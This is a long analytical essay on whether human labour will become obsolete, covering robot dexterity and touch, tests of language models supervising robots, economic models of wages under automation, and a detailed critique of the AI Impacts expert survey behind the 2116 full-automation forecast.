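Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that recordings of hand movements leave out something essential. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete for investment with humanoids.

Brooks begins his argument with the successes of deep learning. Networks that recognise speech don't usually learn from a microphone's raw signal. Engineers first divide the sound into frequency bands, using methods they developed partly for telephones, where they had to work out what a listener needs to hear. Image and language models also depend on people choosing a good way to present the data. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back to someone else, so he thinks companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data.

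Brooks also has evidence that dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

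Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, shared many of these doubts. He proposed a "robot Olympics" of everyday tasks, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought were too hard for robots relying on cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots then did several of them without force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do, and that adding more demonstrations was apparently enough.

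But the robots' success rate on these tasks averaged only about 52 per cent, and using a key took them five times as long as it takes a person. They were rather like the woman with numb fingertips, who could still light the match, but slowly and after several failures. If Brooks thought that robots couldn't do such tasks without touch, he was probably wrong, but he may still be right that they need it to work as quickly and reliably as an employer would want.

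Researchers have also begun to record touch. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues, including Goldberg, collected 100 hours of robot data that includes touch, and built a model that reacts to touch signals from the fingers. The model achieved the best results so far on 12 real-world tasks. This work supports Brooks's view that touch is valuable and weakens his claim that nobody can capture it for machines to learn from. The dataset is small, though, compared with Index, which adds 100 hours of recordings about every three minutes.

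### Language models as supervisors

Language models can answer many questions about kitchens, such as why plates go in racks and what happens to glasses that fall. Berman and colleagues tested whether this ability helps the models control robots. They published their results in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were released, so newer models may do better.

In one set of tests, models controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen for tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models chose every movement themselves, their success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieving the highest rate. The researchers then let the models move a cursor over the camera image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. Evidently much of the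 trouble was judging where things were, which fits the visual mistakes that models made in the Google researchers' test of easy questions.

In another set, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or replace it. All the language models did far better this way than alone. But on the 40 tasks MolmoAct was familiar with, it did better without a language model supervising it. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

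The researchers also created three new tasks, at which MolmoAct failed every time on its own. Some supervisors helped, and Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of its attempts. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, these tasks resemble the situations that Gorbatenko thought machines couldn't handle, because the learned routine doesn't fit them. The supervising models were still poor at telling when the routine was working and should be left alone, and when they needed to take over.

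The language models had similar trouble with a real four-legged robot. A separate network handled the walking, so the models only had to choose where to go, but none could guide the robot once around the office corridors. When told to find a table, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot towards its reflection in a glass door. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small rubbish bin, judged that it was safely off to the left, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it.

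## What would count as human labour being obsolete

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and built a robot that could carry plates, clear tables and calm an angry customer as well as any waiter. Restaurants might still employ people because the robot cost too much, customers liked being served by a person, or the owners hadn't bought one yet. Whether human waiters would then be obsolete depends on what "obsolete" means.

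### Five conditions

People who predict the end of human labour may have any of these conditions in mind:

1. *Every task*: machines can do each task that people do for pay.
2. *Every occupation*: for each occupation, someone could build machines that do the whole job.
3. *Lower cost*: machines do the work more cheaply than people.
4. *Takeover*: machines are actually doing the work.
5. *No living wage*: people can't earn enough from work to live on.

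The date 2116 comes from a survey in which respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. The survey's definitions don't require machines to have actually replaced workers.

Having a machine for every task doesn't guarantee a machine for every occupation. One robot might carry plates, one program take orders and another split bills, but a restaurant also needs someone who notices when a customer is choking and stops other work to help. An occupation can also disappear even though machines can't do all of its tasks. Lift operators could help passengers with their parcels, and the control systems that replaced them can't, but passengers could manage without that help.

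Machines may also be able to do a job but cost too much. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) gives an example in which machines that replace one worker cost $1 billion, while keeping the worker alive costs $1,000. If the machines' price halved every two years, it would fall to $1,000 in about 40 years, because a millionfold reduction takes about 20 halvings.

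Businesses may keep employing people even when a suitable machine is available. The economist Alex Imas gives the example of Starbucks in MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026). The company has automated more and more of its coffee-making to improve its thin margins, but people still work behind the counter, even though the technology to run its shops without staff has existed for years.

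Work may also stop paying enough to live on even if machines can't do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which somebody has to switch the machines on every morning, but additional workers add almost nothing to output. If millions of people compete to do that one task, the wage will fall below the cost of staying alive.

Whether work pays a living wage depends on more than technology. If a government introduced generous benefits, fewer people would look for work, and employers might have to raise wages above subsistence again. Low wages wouldn't necessarily mean poverty, since people could live on benefits, dividends or rent.

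### Jobs in which the person may be part of the service

Korinek and Juelfs call a job "nostalgic" if employers hire people for it just because they are human, even though machines could do it better and more cheaply. Imas describes a "relational sector", in which human involvement is part of the value of what customers buy.

Whether a machine can do a task depends on how we describe the task. A motorcycle can cover 100 metres faster than any sprinter, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still pay to watch human sprinters and chess players. If a sprinter's task is to win a race between people, no machine can ever do it, so "machines can do every task" could never be true and the question would be trivial. It is more useful to describe tasks by their results, such as covering the distance quickly, and to treat the demand for a human as a possible obstacle to machines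 taking over the work.

A priest's tasks, described by their results, include writing sermons and comforting the bereaved. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that a robot might do these better than a human priest, and might even add small imperfections so that nobody could tell it was a robot. They argue that people will keep such jobs only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine is as good or better, and can afford to pay. Their argument overlooks religious rites that count only if an ordained person performs them, since the worshippers aren't comparing quality.

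Judges get their authority from the law, so a program that reached fairer decisions still couldn't pass sentence until legislators allowed it. Korinek and Juelfs think it may come to seem brutish to insist on human judges who are more biased and less consistent than machines. Even when he describes the most alarmed view in *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) includes judges and therapists among the workers who will probably be safe for the immediate future. An elected official could let a machine do all her reading, drafting and deciding while she kept the office. Machines would be doing every task, but the occupation would still require a person until voters or legislators changed the rules.

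In care work, robots can't yet lift and wash people reliably, but software could already do the tasks that consist of talking. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the human touch will protect such jobs. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. His argument is persuasive for diagnosis, where the parents want a correct answer, but less so for companionship, given the research in which AI-generated empathy lost its value once people recognised it as artificial.

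In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, while the value of the AI print didn't change. A carer who has known one patient for years may therefore be harder to replace than a barista who serves hundreds of strangers, though an experiment with prints is weak evidence about either job.

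Machines might eventually be able to do every task in these five jobs more cheaply than people. Even then, people would keep some occupations as long as rules reserved them for humans, or worshippers, spectators, patients or voters insisted on a person. Whether this remaining work paid a living wage would depend on how many people it employed and how much their customers could spend.

The economist Phil Trammell doubts that such jobs will ever make up a large part of the economy. He told Patel to imagine a Mongolian centuries ago who expected machines to satisfy everyone's demand for horses, yurts and yoghurt, leaving people to spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found new machine-made things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

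### Comparative advantage

The Katoikos essay ended with people and robots working side by side, each specialising in what they do better. That can't happen if machines do everything better, but economists have an argument for specialising that doesn't require people to be better at anything. A worker has a *comparative advantage* in a job if her opportunity cost of taking it, the value of the best alternative use of her time, is lower than others'.

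Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives a numerical example. With a certain amount of computing power, an AI produces $1,000 of value in an hour's medical appointment, whereas a human doctor produces $200. With the same computing power, the AI would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Suppose the doctor would produce only $50 in an hour as an engineer. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does the engineering, they produce $1,050 together. If they swap, they produce $2,200, so the doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times as good at it.

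The example depends on computing power being limited. If there were enough for all the engineering worth doing, with some left over, AI could also see the patient. Smith accepts this. When he republished the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, about two years later, he complained that readers thought he was promising good jobs for everyone. His claim was that people might keep well-paid jobs if something limited AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or legal restrictions on the land and energy that data centres use.

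### The machine's cost as a ceiling on wages

Korinek and Juelfs point out that the cost of having a machine do a job puts a ceiling on what people can earn by doing it, unless customers pay extra for a person. If a machine costs r dollars an hour and does m units of work in that time, and a person does h units, the ceiling on the person's hourly wage is

r × h/m

If a robot costs $2 an hour and matches a waiter's output, the waiter's wage can't rise much above $2. If he is three times as good as the robot at calming customers, he could earn up to $6 an hour by doing only that. Calming customers is his comparative advantage, but he still may not be able to live on $6 an hour.

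In Smith's example, computing power costs $2,000 an hour because it can earn that much in engineering. The human doctor does a fifth as much work per hour as the AI, so replacing an hour of her work would take $400 of computing power. It makes sense to employ her instead for the $200 of value she produces. If computing power became so plentiful that it rented for $100 an hour, replacing an hour of her work would cost $20, and she could earn no more than that.

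Smith replies that abundance won't make AI's time cheap, because a richer society will want more of everything and keep finding valuable uses for AI. The price of AI chips gives this some support. Patel noted that the H100, a widely used chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power. But the ceiling depends on the cost of matching a worker, and better software can do the same work with fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of a machine that matched a worker would fall from $200 an hour to about $15 after one year and just over $1 after two. However, Epoch AI measured performance in mathematics, science and games of skill. Other work may not follow the same trend, and robot bodies are unlikely to get cheaper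 that fast.

Smith's condition will probably still hold for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. Running round the clock, the agents using leading models would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with more than three billion workers worldwide.

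A wage of $2 an hour would also buy more than it does now. If robots costing $2 an hour grew the wheat, baked the bread and delivered it, bread would be much cheaper. But nobody can make much more land, and the owners of data centres might bid up its price. So whether people could live on $2 an hour would depend largely on the cost of land and energy, including the land and energy used to produce food.

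This is the main reason for the long-run pessimism in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written by Matthew Barnett in January 2025. He represents the economy's output as

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (including machines that replace workers), K is other capital and W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages are divided by nᶜ. With c = 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves wages. Land would therefore push wages down slowly, and better technology could outweigh it for a long time. Barnett accepts this, but expects technological progress to slow down as it approaches physical limits. He guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

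### The comparison with horses

Korinek and Juelfs quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers with farm horses. Tractors had first made the horses less important and then replaced them. Smith acknowledges that horses' comparative advantage in pulling things didn't save them. They needed stables and people's time, and their owners found more profitable uses for both.

Trade theory takes a country's workers as given and describes how to use them best. As Korinek and Juelfs point out, it doesn't normally cover whether the workers' labour is worth what it costs to keep them alive. Horse owners did ask that question about their animals, and employers could make the same comparison between people and machines.

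People have protections that horses lacked, since they can vote, own property and live on income other than wages. Imas adds that people who used horses for transport cared only about getting there, whereas some customers want a person to serve them. But that preference may not protect many jobs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

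### What the models assume

Restrepo assumes that machines can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, which is limited at any moment but grows without end. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality and perhaps judging court cases, which doesn't. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

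If all work is bottleneck work, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + C₁H₁ + C₂H₂ + …)

Here Q is total computing power and A is the output that each unit of it produces. H₁ is the number of workers with a particular skill, and C₁ is the computing power needed to replace one of them in their most computationally demanding task. Each of these workers earns A × C₁, the value of the computing power she saves. As Q grows, the workers' share of total income approaches zero, but their wages don't.

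Restrepo also proves that total wages will be at least as high as before AI, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to, so in a competitive economy their combined wages can't be lower than what they would produce there. Some workers could still earn less. The proof fails if land is scarce, because the zone would have to compete for it with the AI economy. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, but a waiter who owns no land would receive none of the rent.

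His guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the economy "before AI" in his proof has no computing power. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) start with an economy that already uses machines and find that wages collapse if machines become able to do everything.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse well before machines can do every task. Machines take over tasks in order of how much computation each requires. People earn more than machines while they are scarce in the tasks that only they can do, but automation crowds them into fewer tasks. Once there is as much labour for each of those tasks as there is capital for each automated one, a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If that ratio didn't change, wages would reach their lowest point when machines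 could do 4.6/5.6, or 82 per cent, of tasks.

With their starting values, the wage is about 1.4 units of output, and it falls to 0.5. Workers in the model would also earn 0.5 if there were no machines, so the fall is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee.

The collapse isn't inevitable in their model. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be and enough hard ones remain. A society could also keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, but in the simulation it eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

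| Model | Computing power | Land | Tasks only people can do | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Always scarce | No shortage for people, if necessary because of limits on data centres | None needed | Possibly high for most people |
| Restrepo | Scarce but growing without end | Not scarce in the main result | None, though people may keep some supplementary work | Total at least as high as with no computing power |
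| Korinek and Suh, bounded tasks | Increases the range of tasks machines can do | Left out | None in the end | Collapse |
| Korinek and Suh, unbounded tasks | Increases the range of tasks machines can do | Left out | Always some | Rise for ever if enough remain |
| Korinek and Suh, with a fixed resource | Increases the range of tasks machines can do | Fixed supply of land or minerals | Always some | Peak after about 10 years in one simulation, then decline |
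| Epoch AI | Multiplies quickly | Fixed and essential | None | Probably below subsistence in the long run |

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumption that machines can do everything. In its version, people remain essential if there is even one physical bottleneck task that machines can never do, however much computing power there is. If computing power stops growing, people may remain essential even if machines could do the task, because automating it costs too much. Robots' trouble with bin bags and shirt buttons shows that some physical tasks are hard for them now, but it doesn't show that any are impossible.

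*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the claim in Restrepo's title that people won't be missed. It argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of having people check AI's work. That fits the freelance projects, where agents and automated judges both approved work that people rejected. But machines that could do every task could also do the checking. People would then be needed as checkers only if the law required, or customers wanted, a person to be responsible for the result.

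## The researcher survey behind the 22nd-century date

The year 2116 comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran with academic colleagues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The organisers asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. Taken together, the 2023 respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. The two dates seem inconsistent, because machines that can do every task should be able to do almost any job.

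### The questions

For each survey, the organisers emailed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported answers from 352 researchers in 2016, about a fifth of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when the organisers contacted researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two. Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions. The 2023 survey produced 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

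The milestone for tasks is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The milestone for occupations is *full automation of labour* (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and at lower cost than people.

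Both definitions exclude any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." So neither date is a forecast of when machines will have replaced people.

Some accounts treat the survey's question about when full automation will be feasible as a question about when it will be adopted. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The mistake is easy to make because "full automation of labour" sounds like something that has already happened to the workforce, and because the short definition in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) leaves out the instruction about feasibility.

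The organisers asked each question in two forms. In the *fixed-probabilities* form, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. In the *fixed-years* form, they give the chance that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, because of a mistake in 2016 that the organisers kept to make the surveys comparable.) Someone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both forms.

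### From three answers to a curve

Three answers leave most years blank, so the analysts fit a curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. When k is 2, the chance that the milestone has arrived after t years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

Suppose Anna gives a 10 per cent chance within 10 years, 50 per cent within 30 and 90 per cent within 70. A computer finds the values of k and θ that bring the curve closest to her answers, by minimising the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and the curve's. With k = 2 and θ = 18, the curve gives 10.7, 49.6 and 90.0 per cent at her three dates.

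Ben expects everything to take three times as long as Anna does, and Carla ten times as long. Their curves have the same shape, with scales of 54 and 180. To combine the three forecasts, the analysts average the probabilities for each year:

| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 11% | 1% | 21% |
| 85 | 95% | 47% | 8% | 50% |
| 300 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 82% |

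The group's average curve reaches 50 per cent after 85 years, compared with 30 years for Anna and 300 for Carla. Sceptics affect the later part of the average curve most. It takes about 270 years to reach 80 per cent, while Ben's curve takes 162. If Carla had answered "never", the average could not have risen above 67 per cent. In 2023, the analysts entered "never" as 100 million years, which has practically the same effect.

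Averaging the years respondents gave would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers or said "never". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in the fixed-probabilities form of the question, the median answer for a 50 per cent chance of full automation was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. For example, one respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15 per cent of the fits were extremely poor. But the combined forecast hardly changed when he used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly.

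### The results

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Some summaries give 2136 instead of 2138 for the 2016 survey. The original result was 122 years, which gives 2138, but the abstract of the 2017 paper rounds this to 120, which is probably where 2136 comes from.

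The forecast for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. Part of this may be chance, as fewer than a hundred people answered the question in 2016. The change between 2022 and 2023 is probably real. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in the meantime, and the dates for HLMI and most of the narrower tasks moved earlier too. Its size is much less certain. Among people who received the fixed-probabilities form, Grace and colleagues estimate that the 50 per cent date for full automation moved about 38 years closer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 62 years. (They left out the most extreme answers for this comparison.)

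The 10 per cent dates deserve as much attention as the medians. Respondents to the question that produced the 2116 median also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2037. A government that quoted only the later date might wrongly conclude from the survey that it had a century to prepare.

### A gap of 69 years

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation. HLMI therefore seems to imply full automation, and full automation can't come later. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) makes the same point. In terms of probabilities, for any year y,

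P(FAOL by y) ≥ P(HLMI by y)

The answers break this rule by a wide margin. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047. When Adamczewski reran the published method, the probability of full automation didn't reach 20 per cent until 2051.

The difficulty of combining separate abilities in one machine seems a weak defence of the respondents. A restaurant with a separate machine for each task might seem to need a waiter to help a choking customer, but noticing the customer and deciding what to do first are also tasks, so machines that can do every task can do these. Full automation only requires that somebody could build a suitable machine. Combining the abilities might take a few years, or cost more than expected, but it is hard to believe that it would take 69 years when the machines doing the engineering would be better engineers than any person.

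Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean any individual contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned people at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions on average, and the gap must come mainly from the questions. The gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022, at 77 and 104 years, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

Similar conflicts appear elsewhere in the results. In 2016, the median respondent given the fixed-probabilities form expected an even chance of HLMI in 40 years, but an even chance that machines could replace AI researchers only in 50 years. The 2023 forecasts also put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, though both jobs consist of tasks.

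### What might explain the gap

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the full automation question could have allowed for wars, pandemics or a collapse in funding. This could explain a small gap, but hardly one of 69 years. Suppose HLMI has at least a 50 per cent chance by 2051 without such a disruption, and that it brings full automation. The chance of full automation by 2051 would then fall to 20 per cent only if the probability of a disruption were at least 60 per cent, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Few AI researchers can have thought a disruption that likely over the next 28 years.

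The order of the questions may matter more. Before answering about full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that. So they had a particularly difficult occupation in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. People who answered about HLMI went straight to the question about "every task".

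In the fixed-years form of the 2016 survey, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10 per cent, while the median chance of full automation was 0.01 per cent, a thousand times smaller. The organisers always used the preliminary questions and the word "occupation" together, so we can't separate their effects. The organisers could do so by asking some people about full automation without any preliminary questions.

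Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offer two more explanations in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results. Both occurred to them while they were testing the questions. One is that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". This is plausible, because AI researchers spend their days on tasks such as translating sentences or labelling pictures. If so, 2047 is a forecast for work done on a computer, and 2116 is closer to a forecast that also includes physical work by robots.

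But the occupations that respondents expected to last longest don't fit this explanation well. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by scientists with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, managers with 49, and people in arts, entertainment, sport and media with 39. Some healthcare workers use their hands, but builders, cleaners and cooks don't appear in the top five. Many respondents evidently thought that jobs like their own would be among the hardest to automate. Since then, AI has advanced faster in programming and mathematics than in housework, so respondents who chose a late date with programmers in mind may have expected computer work to take too long to automate and given little thought to other jobs.

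The other suggestion in the preprint is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and gave a date for machines taking over the work. That would make their answers later, perhaps by decades, because businesses and governments can be slow to change. Nobody knows how many people did this. Some researchers hurrying through the questionnaire probably misread the definition, since a group of professional analysts at RAND also misread it.

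### Quick answers about distant years

Respondents also had little time to forecast carefully. AI Impacts estimated that the whole survey would take a median of 16 minutes, and only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive.

Answers to the HLMI question varied with its form, which suggests that many of the researchers didn't have a settled opinion. The combined answers put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away when people gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Both forms used the same definition, and the organisers assigned them at random. The organisers don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

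Answers to the forms differ even more for full automation. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities form expected a 50 per cent chance of it within 70 years, while the median answer on the fixed-years form was a 10 per cent chance within 50 years.

The fixed-years form also stops at 50 years, while 2116 was 93 years away. A respondent who gave the median answer each time would have said 0 per cent within 10 years, 2 per cent within 20 and 10 per cent within 50. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 fits these answers well and reaches 50 per cent after about 158 years. Another common curve, the log-normal, fits them about equally well but reaches 50 per cent after about 229 years, and the answers give no basis for choosing between the two.

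Adamczewski found, reassuringly, that changing the type of curve made little difference once he had combined everybody's answers. But about half of the people whose answers produced the date 2116 said nothing about the period that includes it.

The organisers also used a less direct method, asking researchers how long they had worked in their part of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the field had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median researcher's field would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But it isn't strong evidence for the earlier date, because half of the fields would take longer than 19 years, and machines can't do everything until the slowest necessary field reaches human level.

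A forecast for "every" task depends on the task that is hardest to automate, which is easy to forget unless respondents are asked for an example. The question about occupations may have an advantage here. The HLMI answers may be too early because respondents overlooked the hardest tasks, while the answers about full automation may be too late because respondents focused on one hard job or were thinking about adoption. The survey results don't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

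### Two camps

The combined forecast hides a lot of disagreement. Adamczewski looked at the probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 on each person's curve. These probabilities formed two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100 per cent.

In a group like that, few people put the probability at 50 per cent, even when that is the average. If half of the researchers are nearly certain that full automation will have arrived by a given date and the other half are nearly certain that it won't have, the average is 50 per cent although nobody thinks the odds are even. So it is misleading to say that researchers "expect" full automation in 2116. The combined probability passes 50 per cent around then because the people who think it will have happened begin to outweigh those who don't.

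The sceptics' answers also delay the dates at which the forecast reaches high probabilities. By 2500, most of the individual curves are close to 100 per cent, but a substantial minority remain low and hold the average down. In Adamczewski's rerun of the published method, the combined chance of full automation doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843. His rerun puts the 50 per cent date at 2110 instead of 2116, so even the same method can give slightly different years. The answers about HLMI also vary widely, but they don't split into two camps.

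Published charts can make the researchers' forecasts look closer together than they are, because they show a narrow band around the average, labelled as a 95 per cent confidence interval. This band shows how precisely the organisers know the researchers' average forecast. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95 per cent of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

### The people who didn't answer

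About 85 per cent of the people who received the 2023 survey didn't take part. If their opinions were very different from those of the people who did, the results could be very inaccurate. The organisers tried to prevent this by paying each respondent $50 and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about automation would have less reason to volunteer.

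Grace and colleagues also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't responded. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. They found no significant link between respondents' citations or length of career and when they expected HLMI.

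In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave an even chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than other respondents. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, so a representative sample might have produced slightly earlier dates.

The shortage of people from industry is more worrying, because they may know more about systems that companies haven't released. But none of the differences measured between groups in 2023 comes near 69 years, so the choice of question seems to have affected the date far more than the choice of respondents.

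### A range instead of a median

Most readers see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint and found that seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Anyone who wants to argue that human labour is safe for the rest of the century can instead cite only the date for full automation.

He therefore recommends treating the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing. He pools the answers with equal weight for each question, and for each year takes the median of the individual probabilities instead of the mean. In the earlier example, that would mean using Ben's curve. The result is a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He suggests quoting only the first and last of these figures.

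A range from 2048 to 2103 is better than a single date because it shows that the respondents considered both the middle of this century and the beginning of the next quite possible, and readers won't mistake it for a precise forecast. It leaves a 20 per cent chance that full automation becomes feasible before 2048 and another 20 per cent chance that it becomes feasible after 2103 or never.

But the range is less reliable than it looks. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and the choice greatly affects the later date. With the mean, the 80 per cent dates are 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for full automation. Pooling also produces a compromise between the two questions without removing the contradiction between them, and if one question misled people badly, the compromise is wrong too.

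The range also leaves out how much individuals disagreed. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the forecasts ran from a 1 to a 60 per cent chance, with a quarter lower and a quarter higher. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25 to 100 per cent. Any report of the range should include these figures and the separate dates for tasks and occupations.

### The age of the answers

The researchers answered the survey between 11 and 24 October 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The results did not appear in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* until October 2025, so readers could mistake them for more recent opinions.

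Sarma and colleagues still described the survey in early 2026 as the most recent large one of its kind. In November, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about what should happen, and it doesn't update the dates for HLMI or full automation. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters revised its forecasts in June, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

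The date 2116 still comes from answers that 774 people gave almost three years before GPT-6 Astra learned to play unfamiliar games as efficiently as a person. Many of them would probably give an earlier date now, as respondents did in 2023 after a year of rapid progress. But the forecast for full automation moved later between 2016 and 2022, even though AI improved a great deal in those years, so nobody can work out the new date by extending the trend.

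## Other forecasts and how well forecasts have done

Forecasters have published newer estimates, but few cover all human labour. The most detailed come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since the summer of 2025. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments.

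### Non-physical work

In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

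Such a system could do a restaurant's accounts and answer its phone, but it wouldn't need to be able to carry plates. It might not replace the bookkeeper either, since few owners would pay $100 for a system to do work that a person does for $20. The survey that produced the date 2116 used a stricter condition, under which machines had to do physical work too, and to work more cheaply than people.

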